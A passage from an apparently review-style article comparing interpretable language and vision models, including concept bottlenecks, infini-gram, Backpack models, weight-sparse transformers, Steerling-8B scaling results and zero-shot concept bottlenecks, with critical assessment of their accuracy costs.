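| AG News (4 topics) | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 92.6 / 94.5 | 94.7 / 95.4 |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 / 99.1 | 99.3 / 99.3 |

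With the correction, CB-LLM scores within about two points of its black box in every comparison, and sometimes higher. Its largest lead, 2.3 points for Gemma 2 on Yelp, probably reflects a badly tuned baseline, because the much smaller RoBERTa scored higher than the Gemma black box. Such problems are common in this field. Scherp and colleagues found that published scores for the same BERT model on the same data differed by up to 13 points.

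The correction makes these results hard to interpret. If a review praises the lobster but complains about the price, and its overall label is negative, the correction marks "amazing flavors" as absent even though the reviewer liked the food. After training on enough such examples, the concept scores partly encode the category, which is a form of leakage. Badly chosen concepts could reach high accuracy in the same way, as long as each one belonged to a category. However, the network doesn't follow the correction completely. In a similar example from Sun and colleagues, both "overpriced" and "amazing flavors" were active.

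Without the correction, the RoBERTa version lost 4.5 to 5 points on three datasets and 0.9 on DBpedia. Using named concepts probably reduces accuracy by less than this, since the network that scored the concepts made mistakes. A better labeller helped on some tasks. When Llama 3 labelled the concepts for 1,000 texts per dataset, the resulting bottleneck scored 92.7 percent on SST2 and 95.3 percent on Yelp, losses of 1.9 and 2.4 points, but it lost 5.4 points on AG News. A fair estimate of the loss on these datasets is therefore roughly zero to five points, depending on the task and on how far one trusts the corrected scores.

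The readable layer allows useful changes. Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" in the Yelp model, which changed its classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79 percent of those reviews as containing complaints about prices. Getting a similar effect in a word-count model would require changing the weights of many separate phrases.

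For classification, the gap to the best available system may also be modest. Scherp and colleagues found that large generative models given a few examples generally did not beat fine-tuned transformers when training data was plentiful. But the generative models they tested were mostly GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and 3, so the finding may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### When the output is the whole vocabulary

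A few hundred concepts can be enough to classify text into 14 topics, but generating text also requires choices those concepts do not cover, such as whether the next word should be "although" or "but". Sun and colleagues faced this problem when they built a version of CB-LLM that writes text, using Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The named concepts were just the labels of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. Nearly everything else needed to pick a word had to come through a residual channel, a parallel layer of unnamed values.

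Without intervention, the layer of unnamed values also learns the topic, so changing the named concepts has little effect. To prevent this, a small classifier is trained to predict the concept from the unnamed values, while the layer is trained to make that prediction impossible. With this change, 85 percent of generated news texts matched the topic a user had chosen, up from 52 percent.

Adding concepts probably made the generated text somewhat worse. Sun and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 3 to measure the text's perplexity, where lower is better, and compared it with that of text from a fine-tuned Llama 3 without concepts. Perplexity was 13.0 with concepts and 6.6 without for Yelp reviews, 18.3 and 12.5 for news, 116.2 and 84.7 for film reviews, and 37.6 and 41.5 for DBpedia. They regard these differences as minor because text that lacks fluency can score around 500, but the Yelp figure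 nearly doubled. This measure also differs from ordinary perplexity on human text, and a model can score well on it by writing bland sentences. The concepts let a person see the topic or tone of the text, but they explain almost nothing about why the model chose a particular word.

### Looking up the next word

An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, works by counting and needs no concepts. It finds where the last few tokens occur in its training text and predicts the token that most often came next. Designers usually stopped at sequences of five tokens because tables of longer ones became too large.

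Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed that limit. Their model finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and computes

P(next token) = count(ending + next token) / count(ending).

For example, if the longest matching ending were "educated at Trinity", and "College" followed 36 of its 40 occurrences, the model would give "College" a probability of 0.9. To count quickly, it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the computer only has to find the first and the last.

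The model has no trained weights, but it needs seven bytes of storage per token, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. With 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of varied text, it correctly predicted 47 percent of the next tokens in human writing, compared with 29 percent for a five-token model. Accuracy rose above 75 percent when the match was at least 15 tokens long. The model was good at finishing common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts when it had to predict the start of a name.

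Infini-gram has no usable perplexity of its own, because it gives zero probability to any continuation that never followed the matched ending, and a single such token in the test text makes perplexity infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed its predictions with those of neural models. The mixture lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights from 4.65 to 3.95. The 13-billion version with infini-gram reached 4.42, better than the 70-billion version alone. Infini-gram's counts evidently contain information that those networks lack. But the mixture is mostly a black box, and in early tests infini-gram's occasional irrelevant predictions could make generated text digress. Liu and colleagues say the combination is not ready to replace neural models.

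Each prediction has an unusually complete explanation, because a user can open the documents the counts came from. This also makes the search engine useful without the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, which uses the search engine to find passages in a neural model's output that appear word for word in the training data. A match does not show that the network relied on the matching document.

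Counts from a corpus don't help much with a name that first appears in the text being predicted. Transformers often handle this with induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) built this behaviour by hand and added it to infini-gram. Their model, Induction-Gram, searches the current text for exact matches and for passages with a similar meaning. It improved next-token accuracy on the Pile by about 20 points over infini-gram. *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* describes a later version that gained up to 25 points over other interpretable models, narrowing but not closing the gap to neural models.

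The search for similar passages relies on a small transformer. A reader can see which earlier passage the model copied from, but not why the transformer scored the two passages as similar. Prototype networks for images have the same weakness.

### Words with fixed meanings

A Backpack language model keeps a full transformer but limits how it can affect the output. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed lists of numbers, called sense vectors, which are the same in every sentence. The transformer reads the context and only decides how much weight each sense gets. The model then adds them up:

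output = Σ over words i and senses s of α(i, s) × v(i, s),

where v(i, s) is sense s of word i and α(i, s) is its weight, which is never negative. The score of each possible next word depends linearly on this sum, so it splits exactly into contributions from the senses. Suppose that, at full weight, one sense of "river" adds 2 to the score of "water" and one sense of "bank" adds 1. If the transformer gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.3, they add 1.0 and 0.3.

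A person can list the words that each sense makes more likely, and can edit a sense knowing that the change applies wherever the word appears. The transformer computes the weights, so how they are set remains opaque. The sum also gets long, because a 500-word passage with 16 senses per word makes 8,000 contributions to every prediction.

*Backpack Language Models* (2023) reports that a Backpack with 170 million weights had almost the same perplexity on web text as a transformer with 124 million, which is the size of the Backpack's own context network. The Backpack was better than the transformer at predicting the last word of a passage and worse on a test of grammar. The interpretable design therefore needed 37 percent more weights and slower training to reach a similar perplexity. The extra weights are a disadvantage because a transformer with 170 million weights would probably have done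 better than one with 124 million.

Several senses per word were essential. In smaller models with a shorter training run, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. Adding senses makes the model more accurate but gives people more to read.

*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) repeated the comparison in Chinese, where the model builds words from single characters. A Backpack with 134 million weights performed comparably to a transformer with 104 million. The first result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to English or to one dataset, but the models in both comparisons are tiny. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, points out that adding up fixed senses may be too limited where meanings interact in more complicated ways. If so, the Backpack's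 disadvantage could grow in models with enough capacity to learn those interactions.

### Aligned weights and many small experts

B-cos language models adapt B-cos networks, which make a vision model's calculation for each photograph equivalent to a single matrix. To build one, researchers replace the linear steps in an ordinary pretrained model with B-cos steps and then fine-tune it. The resulting model should show how much each input word contributed to an output but, as with the image maps, it would not explain how the network used those words.

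Other designs modify a mixture of experts, an architecture that many large language models use for efficiency. Each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If every expert handled one recognisable subject, the router's choices would be an explanation. In ordinary models the experts are too broad for their selection to explain much, because developers train the router mainly to spread the work evenly.

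MoE-X is designed to make the inside of each expert easier to interpret. It uses ReLU, which zeroes negative values, so only some of an expert's units are active for any token, and each active unit should be more likely to stand for one thing. MONET instead uses hundreds of thousands of very small experts, which is feasible because it assembles them from shared pieces. For example, 500 possible first halves and 500 possible second halves give 250,000 experts from only 1,000 stored pieces.

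In both designs, a person can see which experts or units were active and then study the texts that activate them. The person still has to name them, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that an expert has a recognisable subject. Very large numbers of experts also make training less stable, because the router may rarely select many of them. Gao and colleagues describe B-cos language models, MoE-X and MONET without giving their scores alongside those of matched transformers, so their account is better evidence that the designs are readable than that they are accurate.

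The main uncertainty about all of these language models is how well they work at larger sizes. Gao and colleagues, who covered work up to late 2025, found that researchers had tested most intrinsically interpretable designs, including MONET, only at small or moderate scale. The Chinese Backpack repeated earlier work in another language, not at a larger size. Researchers have tested CB-LLM on several backbones, with up to 2 billion weights for classification and 13 billion for text generation, but always by adding concepts to a pretrained black-box model. Weight-sparse transformers and Steerling-8B, an interpretable language model with 8 billion weights, are more direct tests of what happens when developers build in the constraint from the start.

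## Scaling experiments: what interpretability costs as language models grow

Two recent projects trained interpretable language models from scratch at several sizes and reached very different estimates of the penalty for interpretability. Researchers at OpenAI removed nearly all the connections from their transformers and estimated that the resulting models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. The company Guide Labs added a layer of concepts to its transformers and found a small penalty that did not appear to grow with model size. A much smaller experiment on simple stories helps explain why the two estimates differ so much.

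### A transformer with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel it could read from or write to, so even a simple behaviour can involve a very large number of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose neurons have only a few connections each. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The share they kept started at 100 percent and usually shrank over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, they kept about one weight in 1,000, which would leave a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with about 4,200 nonzero entries instead of 4.2 million.

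The models were small and were trained only on Python code, which Gao and colleagues had generated with other language models. Most could process only 256 tokens at a time. To test them, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

To measure interpretability, the team searched for the smallest part of each network that could do a task alone. They treated the network as a set of nodes, such as single neurons, connected by edges, which are the nonzero weights. They used a pruning algorithm, which switched nodes off by freezing them at their average values, to find the smallest set that kept the task loss at 0.15. This loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 percent (e to the power −0.15). The remaining nodes and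 the edges between them form the circuit for that task. The main measure of interpretability was the average number of edges per circuit, with fewer edges indicating a more interpretable network.

Circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on its task collapsed. So the model relied on these circuits for the task, and the pruning had not just found some other part of the network that could be made to perform it.

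The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Near the start of the network, one neuron is positive after an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. The circuit uses only one more step, although ten layers of processing are available. In that step, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then writes a double mark if the copied signal is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

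Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. If each open bracket counted as 1, two of them among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens would give only 0.02. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unknown failure from a circuit is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a neuron.

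These examples are favourable because the team chose tasks that looked simple. They worked through only three by hand and spent about a day on each circuit. For more complex tasks, many nodes still served several purposes at once. Even the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

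### The price of sparse wiring

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss, a direct trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights eased this trade-off, lowering the loss and shrinking the circuits. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron ends up with fewer of them. Training on more text was less helpful because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

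A zero weight takes nearly as long to process as a nonzero one. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save no time. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Training wastes more computation because it has to compute an update for every weight, including the zeros, before selecting which weights to keep.

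Gao and colleagues estimate that, overall, their method needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model with comparable ability, for both training and use. This is a rough range, not a curve, so it does not show whether the multiple rises or falls with model size. But they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much compute their own method needs.

Some of this inefficiency is avoidable, because many neurons in these models end up doing nothing and better software could skip more of the zeros. Gao and colleagues still think that networks with scattered zeros are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, even on specialised chips, because fetching weights one at a time takes extra wiring. They conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way.

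Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, the small transformer in the Backpack experiments had 124 million weights. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for the same circuits in stronger black boxes. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translators between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model produced. This result is early, and the method is meant to explain black boxes rather than replace them.

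### Steerling-8B: adding up concepts at the end

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, kept the transformer's internal structure unchanged. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and a concept module between its last layer and its output. It is a diffusion language model, which means it learns to fill in masked tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

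No suitable list of concepts existed for a general language model, so Guide Labs built one. Its system, Atlas, tagged millions of documents with free-form descriptions and merged hundreds of millions of tags into 33,732 named concepts. These include broad subjects such as sports, narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and styles such as sarcasm. An automatic annotator then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. The model also learns 101,196 unnamed concepts.

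For each position in the text, the transformer's last layer produces a list of numbers, h. The module splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1, and u is the same for the unnamed concepts. The residual ε is whatever remains after subtracting k and u from h. The output layer is linear, so the score of each candidate token y splits exactly as well:

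score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y holds the output weights for that token. Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 8, with 3 from named concepts, 4 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual. If "football" supplied 2 of the 3, a reader could say that this concept accounts for a quarter of the score. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

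The three parts add up to h by definition, so at inference the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without the module. The information-theoretic limit on concept bottlenecks therefore doesn't apply, because the residual carries anything the concepts miss. To discourage the model from relying on the residual, the developers randomly drop some of it during training and add loss terms that reward accurate concept scores and penalise overlap between named and unnamed concepts.

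Madsen and colleagues also tested a model with about 1.5 billion weights and no residual. Its loss was worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at around 31 percent instead of 36. Guessing gives 25 percent, so removing the residual cut the model's advantage over guessing by nearly half, even though it still had all the unnamed concepts. They kept the residual, partly because they did not know how removing it would affect larger models.

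In Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts together supply 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions to the output scores. This combined share can be high even when the named concepts contribute little. In the "goal" example, it would be 7 out of 8, or 87.5 percent, although the named concepts supplied less than half of the score.

### Is the cost fixed?

To find out how the cost changes with size, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two were ordinary: a transformer that predicts text from left to right and a diffusion model. The other two were the same designs with a concept module. For each family they chose four compute budgets, and at each budget they compared four to six model sizes, giving the larger models less text so that the total compute stayed about equal. A curve through those results gave the lowest loss achievable at each budget. They then fitted

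lowest loss = a × C^α

to the four lowest losses in each family, where C is compute. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A second formula, fitted to all the models in a family, estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited size and data.

| Family | Exponent α | 90% interval | Loss floor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
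| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

With each tenfold increase in compute, loss falls by about 13 percent for the ordinary left-to-right models and about 15 percent for the concept models. For the diffusion models, the figures are about 11 and 15 percent. Taken literally, these rates imply that the interpretable models would eventually overtake the black boxes. Madsen and colleagues describe the effect of the concept module as "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and conclude that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale. But the offset they mean is a change in the exponent, so the gap between the ordinary and concept models does not stay fixed as compute increases.

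The paper explains that the concept models' improvement with size looks steeper than it really is because the small ones start with an unusually high loss. Every concept model carries the same library of concepts, so the smallest has 9.2 million weights in its transformer and about 74 million in its concept module. By the paper's formula for compute, the module nearly triples the arithmetic per token at that size but adds only about 3 percent in Steerling-8B. On the same compute budget, the smallest concept model can therefore train on only about a third as much text as its ordinary counterpart.

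The same handicap could hide a performance loss that grows with model size. If the concept module interfered more with large models than with small ones, the library's lighter burden on large models would counteract that effect, and the sweep could not separate the two. A fairer test would enlarge the library along with the model, or fit the curves only to models large enough for the module's size not to matter.

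The fitted loss floors are another reason to be cautious about extrapolating. A floor should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, which does not depend on whether the model has a concept module. Yet in both pairs, the fitted floor is about 0.7 lower for the model with concepts. The fits are evidently too imprecise to determine the floor, as the wide intervals suggest.

The sweep also covers less than the "three orders of magnitude" of compute that Madsen and colleagues claim. Their listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary families, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for the concept families, a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest budget in the sweep.

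The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is reasonably accurate for such a large extrapolation, and much closer than the 2.25 a straight line would have predicted. But it compares the concept models only with their own trend. Guide Labs did not train an ordinary 8-billion-weight model on the same data, so the performance gap between the two kinds of model at that size is unknown. The gap showed no sign of growing among the small models in the sweep, which is useful evidence that it stays constant but does not establish it.

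Madsen and colleagues also found that the models became more interpretable as compute grew, by all four of their measures. For one measure, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words that a concept promotes fit the concept's name, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77. Ratings improved mainly with more training text, while larger models were better at keeping named and unnamed concepts apart. In the weight-sparse models, by contrast, more text generally made the circuits harder to read. However, three of the four measures track things that Guide Labs trained its models to do, so some improvement with compute is expected.

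### Steerling-8B against its peers

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. They estimate that each of the six used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B. The table gives the models' scores, in percent, before any training to follow instructions. The average covers seven tests, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

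| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six peers average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11 percent below them, close to the 10 percent the company reports. That average combines two models that Steerling-8B slightly outscores, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, with four that outscore it by 8 to 16 points. On MMLU, it trails those four by 17 to 20 points.

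Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that test, it would average 52.9, behind Llama 2 at 54.0 and DeepSeek at 54.6. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 after the main training run and rose to 44.4 after a shorter final stage with much more mathematics and code. The lead therefore probably reflects the choice of training data and has little to do with the architecture.

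The deficits are just as hard to attribute to interpretability. Guide Labs used less compute and also made a mistake unrelated to concepts, increasing the share of masked text during training until the model had too little context to learn from. MMLU accuracy peaked about halfway through the main run, then fell by roughly a quarter to 29.8 percent, not far above guessing. The final stage raised it to 46.4 percent. Diffusion probably doesn't explain the gap, since LLaDA is also a diffusion model.

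Most of the peer models' scores come from their developers' own reports, and the tests may have been set up differently. OLMo 2 scored 79.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. This is more than 26 points above any other model in the comparison, which suggests that OLMo 2 was tested with a different question format.

Steerling-8B did worse after instruction training, though the six tests were partly different. It averaged 33.6, compared with 27.9 for Llama 2, 37.4 for DeepSeek, and 51.7 to 55.4 for OLMo 2, LLaDA and Llama 3. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive for the compute used, but that is generous for a model about 20 points behind three of its five peers. The gap to frontier models is even wider, although most of it must come from differences in size and training.

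Guide Labs designed the model, ran the experiments and chose the peer models for comparison, and it has a commercial interest in showing that making a model interpretable sacrifices little. Its paper does disclose the masking mistake, the handicap of the fixed library and the damage from removing the residual, which makes it possible to check the headline claims. Outside audits of Steerling-8B examine how much its concepts explain rather than these claims.

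### Simple stories, with and without a residual

Barbiero and colleagues compared five kinds of language model, all small enough that training them took little compute. The models shared a four-layer transformer design, had a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The researchers used Guide Labs' Atlas procedure to extract 623 concepts from the text.

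One model was an ordinary transformer with about 4.2 million weights. Another predicted every token from the concepts alone. The remaining three added a residual to the concepts. One left the residual unrestricted, one was trained in the style of Steerling, and one followed the paper's own design, which uses isolation to keep the residual from affecting how the concept part learns.

The model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary transformer. As in the text-generation version of CB-LLM, the named concepts do not determine most word choices.

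Adding a residual removed most of the gap. The unrestricted and Steerling-style models came "within a small factor" of the ordinary transformer, and the researchers' own design had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models. When they switched off its residual, perplexity rose to about that of the model with concepts alone, so its fluent text depended on information outside the named concepts.

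Barbiero and colleagues say in their abstract that their models "match" equivalent opaque ones. In their results section, they make the weaker but more accurate claim that residuals "close most of" the gap. The perplexity chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which a difference of 10 or 20 percent looks tiny beside a tenfold one, but removing such a difference can take much more compute. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 2 and an interpretable one has a perplexity 10 percent higher. If loss falls with compute as it did for Guide Labs' ordinary left-to-right models, the interpretable model would need about 2.2 times the compute to catch up.

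The models also differed in size, so even equal perplexity would not have meant equal performance for the same number of parameters. The proposed design had about 6 million parameters, 43 percent more than the ordinary transformer, and the version with an unrestricted residual had 9.8 million.

The experiment is more informative about control. Barbiero and colleagues changed the concept scores by hand and measured how much the predicted next words changed. An unrestricted residual absorbed most of the effect, leaving it about a third as large as in the model with concepts alone. In their own design, the effect was about two thirds as large. The Steerling-style model showed the weakest effect on this measure, but the comparison is not quite fair because changing a concept in that model means adding its vector to the transformer's early layers. When the researchers switched whole groups of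 related concepts on or off, the Steerling-style model showed the largest difference in how often it favoured the matching words.

### Why the estimates of cost disagree

OpenAI and Guide Labs made different parts of their models readable. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer is meant to let a person follow a behaviour through every connection from the input to the answer, so the sparsity constraint applies to every layer. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B lets a person see which concepts contributed to an answer, and the split into concepts happens after the transformer's last layer. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

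For the Python text that opens with a double quotation mark, a reader of the weight-sparse model can see which neuron detects the mark, which one stores its type and which attention head carries that information to the end. In Steerling-8B, a reader might learn that a concept such as "Python programming" raised the score of the closing mark. The module would not show how the transformer found the opening mark or stored its type.

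The Guide Labs design loses little performance, largely because it does not restrict what the transformer computes and has a residual for anything the concepts miss. Accuracy fell substantially in both experiments without a residual. It fell far more on TinyStories, where the model had only 623 named concepts, than in the Guide Labs test, where it also had about 100,000 unnamed ones. The weight-sparse models have almost no way around their constraint. The main exception is a full table of how often one token follows another, which Gao and colleagues added because it is easy to understand and means the sparse weights don't have to memorise those pairs.

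The teams also measure the penalty for interpretability in different units. Gao and colleagues estimate how much more compute a sparse model needs to reach the same ability, while Madsen and colleagues compare losses as compute grows. The fitted curve for ordinary left-to-right models allows a rough conversion, although the OpenAI models learned from different data. On that curve, a model with a hundredth of the compute has a loss about 32 percent higher, and one with a thousandth has a loss about 51 percent higher. The concept module in Steerling-8B adds about 3 percent more arithmetic, which would raise the loss by only about 0.2 percent. The module's training objectives may raise it further, but measuring that effect would require an ordinary 8-billion-weight model trained on the same data.

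## Transfer tests: are interpretable models confined to single tasks?

Most of the comparisons so far measure how much accuracy an interpretable model loses on a single task, such as naming birds or predicting the next token. Critics also argue that interpretable models, unlike deep networks, cannot transfer what they learn on one task to others.

The argument has four steps:

1. Training on large, varied data gives a deep network features that are useful for many tasks. A network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs is also a good starting point for recognising aircraft or tumours.
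2. An interpretable model needs concepts, prototypes or rules that fit its task. "Hooked bill" is no use for reading X-rays, and all 2,000 of ProtoPNet's prototypes for CUB-200 are pieces of bird photographs.
3. Designers therefore have to start again for each new task, with new labels and new training.
4. Developers meanwhile keep improving general models, and each improvement helps with many tasks at once, so the gap widens.

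Some designers of interpretable models partly accept that these models are confined to single tasks. In the seminar talk *Toward Informative, Training-free, and Task-agnostic Inherently Interpretability*, Yamaguchi (2026) lists dependence on the learned task as one of three unsolved problems with concept bottleneck models.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretable models are held back more by limited general applicability than by lower accuracy. Like Rudin, Madsen and colleagues think that interpretable models need not be less accurate in practice. They think the bigger problem is that companies prefer ready-made general-purpose models and consider interpretability later, while most researchers work only on predictive performance. Designers of interpretable models are therefore "always catching up". Insurers and lenders usually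 lack the staff to build a custom interpretable network, so they are left to choose between an uncompetitive decision tree and a competitive pretrained language model.

This claim is mainly about what companies buy and what researchers work on. It could be true even if interpretable designs transferred well but nobody had yet trained a large one.

Interpretable models do not always need task-specific parts. ProtoPNet's prototypes are specific to birds, but its backbone is an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet, so only the readable stage is learned from scratch. Researchers can therefore transfer a model by adding a readable stage to an opaque backbone that already works for many tasks. They can also use a network with constraints in every layer and carry its features from task to task. With an opaque backbone, people can see how the model uses its features, but not why those features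 work on a task the network was never trained for.

### What general networks do

CLIP was an early example of broad transfer in vision. To sort photographs into new categories, a user writes each category's name into a short caption, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector lies closest to the photograph's. Arya and colleagues list scores for the ResNet-50 version on 38 tests. Without training on any of those datasets, it scored 94 percent on ten kinds of everyday object, 86 percent on pet breeds and 54 percent on car models. But it scored only 30 percent on photographs of house numbers and 3 percent, about chance, on locating a simple shape.

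GPT-3 did something similar for text in 2020. With few-shot prompting, a user could put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern with no change to its weights. GPT-3 answered about 44 percent of MMLU's questions correctly this way. A leading general model in 2026 takes images as well as text, answers questions in most academic subjects, writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer with one set of weights.

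### Readable stages on a general backbone

In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) added a readable stage to CLIP without further training. Their model, Z-CBM, draws its concepts for every task from one bank of about 5 million phrases, which they extracted from the captions in four image collections.

For each photograph, the model finds the 2,048 phrases whose CLIP vectors lie closest to the photograph's vector. It then rebuilds that vector as a weighted sum of phrases, choosing the weights W that minimise

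‖f − FW‖² + λ‖W‖₁,

where f is the photograph's vector, F holds the phrase vectors, and ‖W‖₁ adds up the sizes of the weights. The λ term pushes many weights to zero, which shortens the explanation. Finally, the model picks the category whose name lies closest to the rebuilt vector FW.

The model correctly identified the breed in one photograph of a West Highland white terrier. The phrases with the largest weights included "beige blanket coat", "white wheaten dog" and "modern sofa", with a negative weight for "maltese dog terrier". Label-free CBM, a concept model trained on ImageNet, classified the same photograph as "pajamas".

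Z-CBM averaged 54.3 percent over twelve datasets, ranging from aircraft to satellite images, while CLIP itself averaged 53.7 percent. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried stronger backbones on ImageNet. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Backbone | Black box | Z-CBM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.88 | 62.70 | +0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.87 | 73.19 | +0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.20 | 77.81 | +0.61 |
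| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 79.03 | 78.27 | −0.76 |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 83.85 | 83.40 | −0.45 |

The small gains may arise because CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in somewhat separate regions. Category names are text, so rebuilding a photograph's vector from the vectors of phrases can move it closer to them. The two strongest backbones, which probably already match images and text better, lost a little accuracy.

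These results suggest that interpretable models can improve as general models do. Z-CBM's accuracy rose from 62.7 to 83.4 percent with better backbones, using the same bank of phrases and no new training. The results also suggest that concepts need not be specific to a task. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced their bank with about 4,000 phrases that GPT-3 had written for the ImageNet categories, accuracy with the smallest backbone fell from 62.7 to 59.2 percent.

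The same pattern held with some training on each dataset. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features averaged 79.0 percent over the twelve datasets, and its Z-CBM version averaged 78.3 percent. Three concept models that learned separate concept weights for each dataset averaged between 74.0 and 76.4 percent.

Matching CLIP doesn't show that Z-CBM describes pictures well, however. As with the 20,000 common words that Sammani and colleagues used to convert existing classifiers, a long list of phrases can preserve a picture's features without describing the picture well. On the smallest backbone, Z-CBM can use up to 2,048 phrases to rebuild a vector of 512 numbers. A larger bank makes the vector easier to rebuild as well as widening the vocabulary, so the comparison with GPT-3's list doesn't settle whether the phrases describe the picture well. A more direct test used the 312 bird attributes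 from CUB-200 as the bank. Z-CBM's concept accuracy was 60.5 percent, against 71.6 percent for a bottleneck trained on the human labels. The phrases carry information about the picture, but the model gets many of them wrong.

Sammani and colleagues also chose a general vocabulary over a task-specific one. Their converted classifiers can caption photographs without training on captions, and the researchers report better results than earlier methods based on CLIP. But the general vocabulary doesn't make the classifiers general, because the network that translates each classifier's features into text learned only from that classifier's probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

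Z-CBM still only chooses among categories. For other tasks, Yamaguchi describes unfinished work on relational bottleneck models, which convert systems that answer free-form questions about images. The system first lists what it sees as triples, such as (cat, stands on, branch), and rates the importance of each. It then removes the image and writes its answer from the triples alone. The probability of each next token is

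p(token) ∝ Π p(token | triple k, question, answer so far)^s(k),

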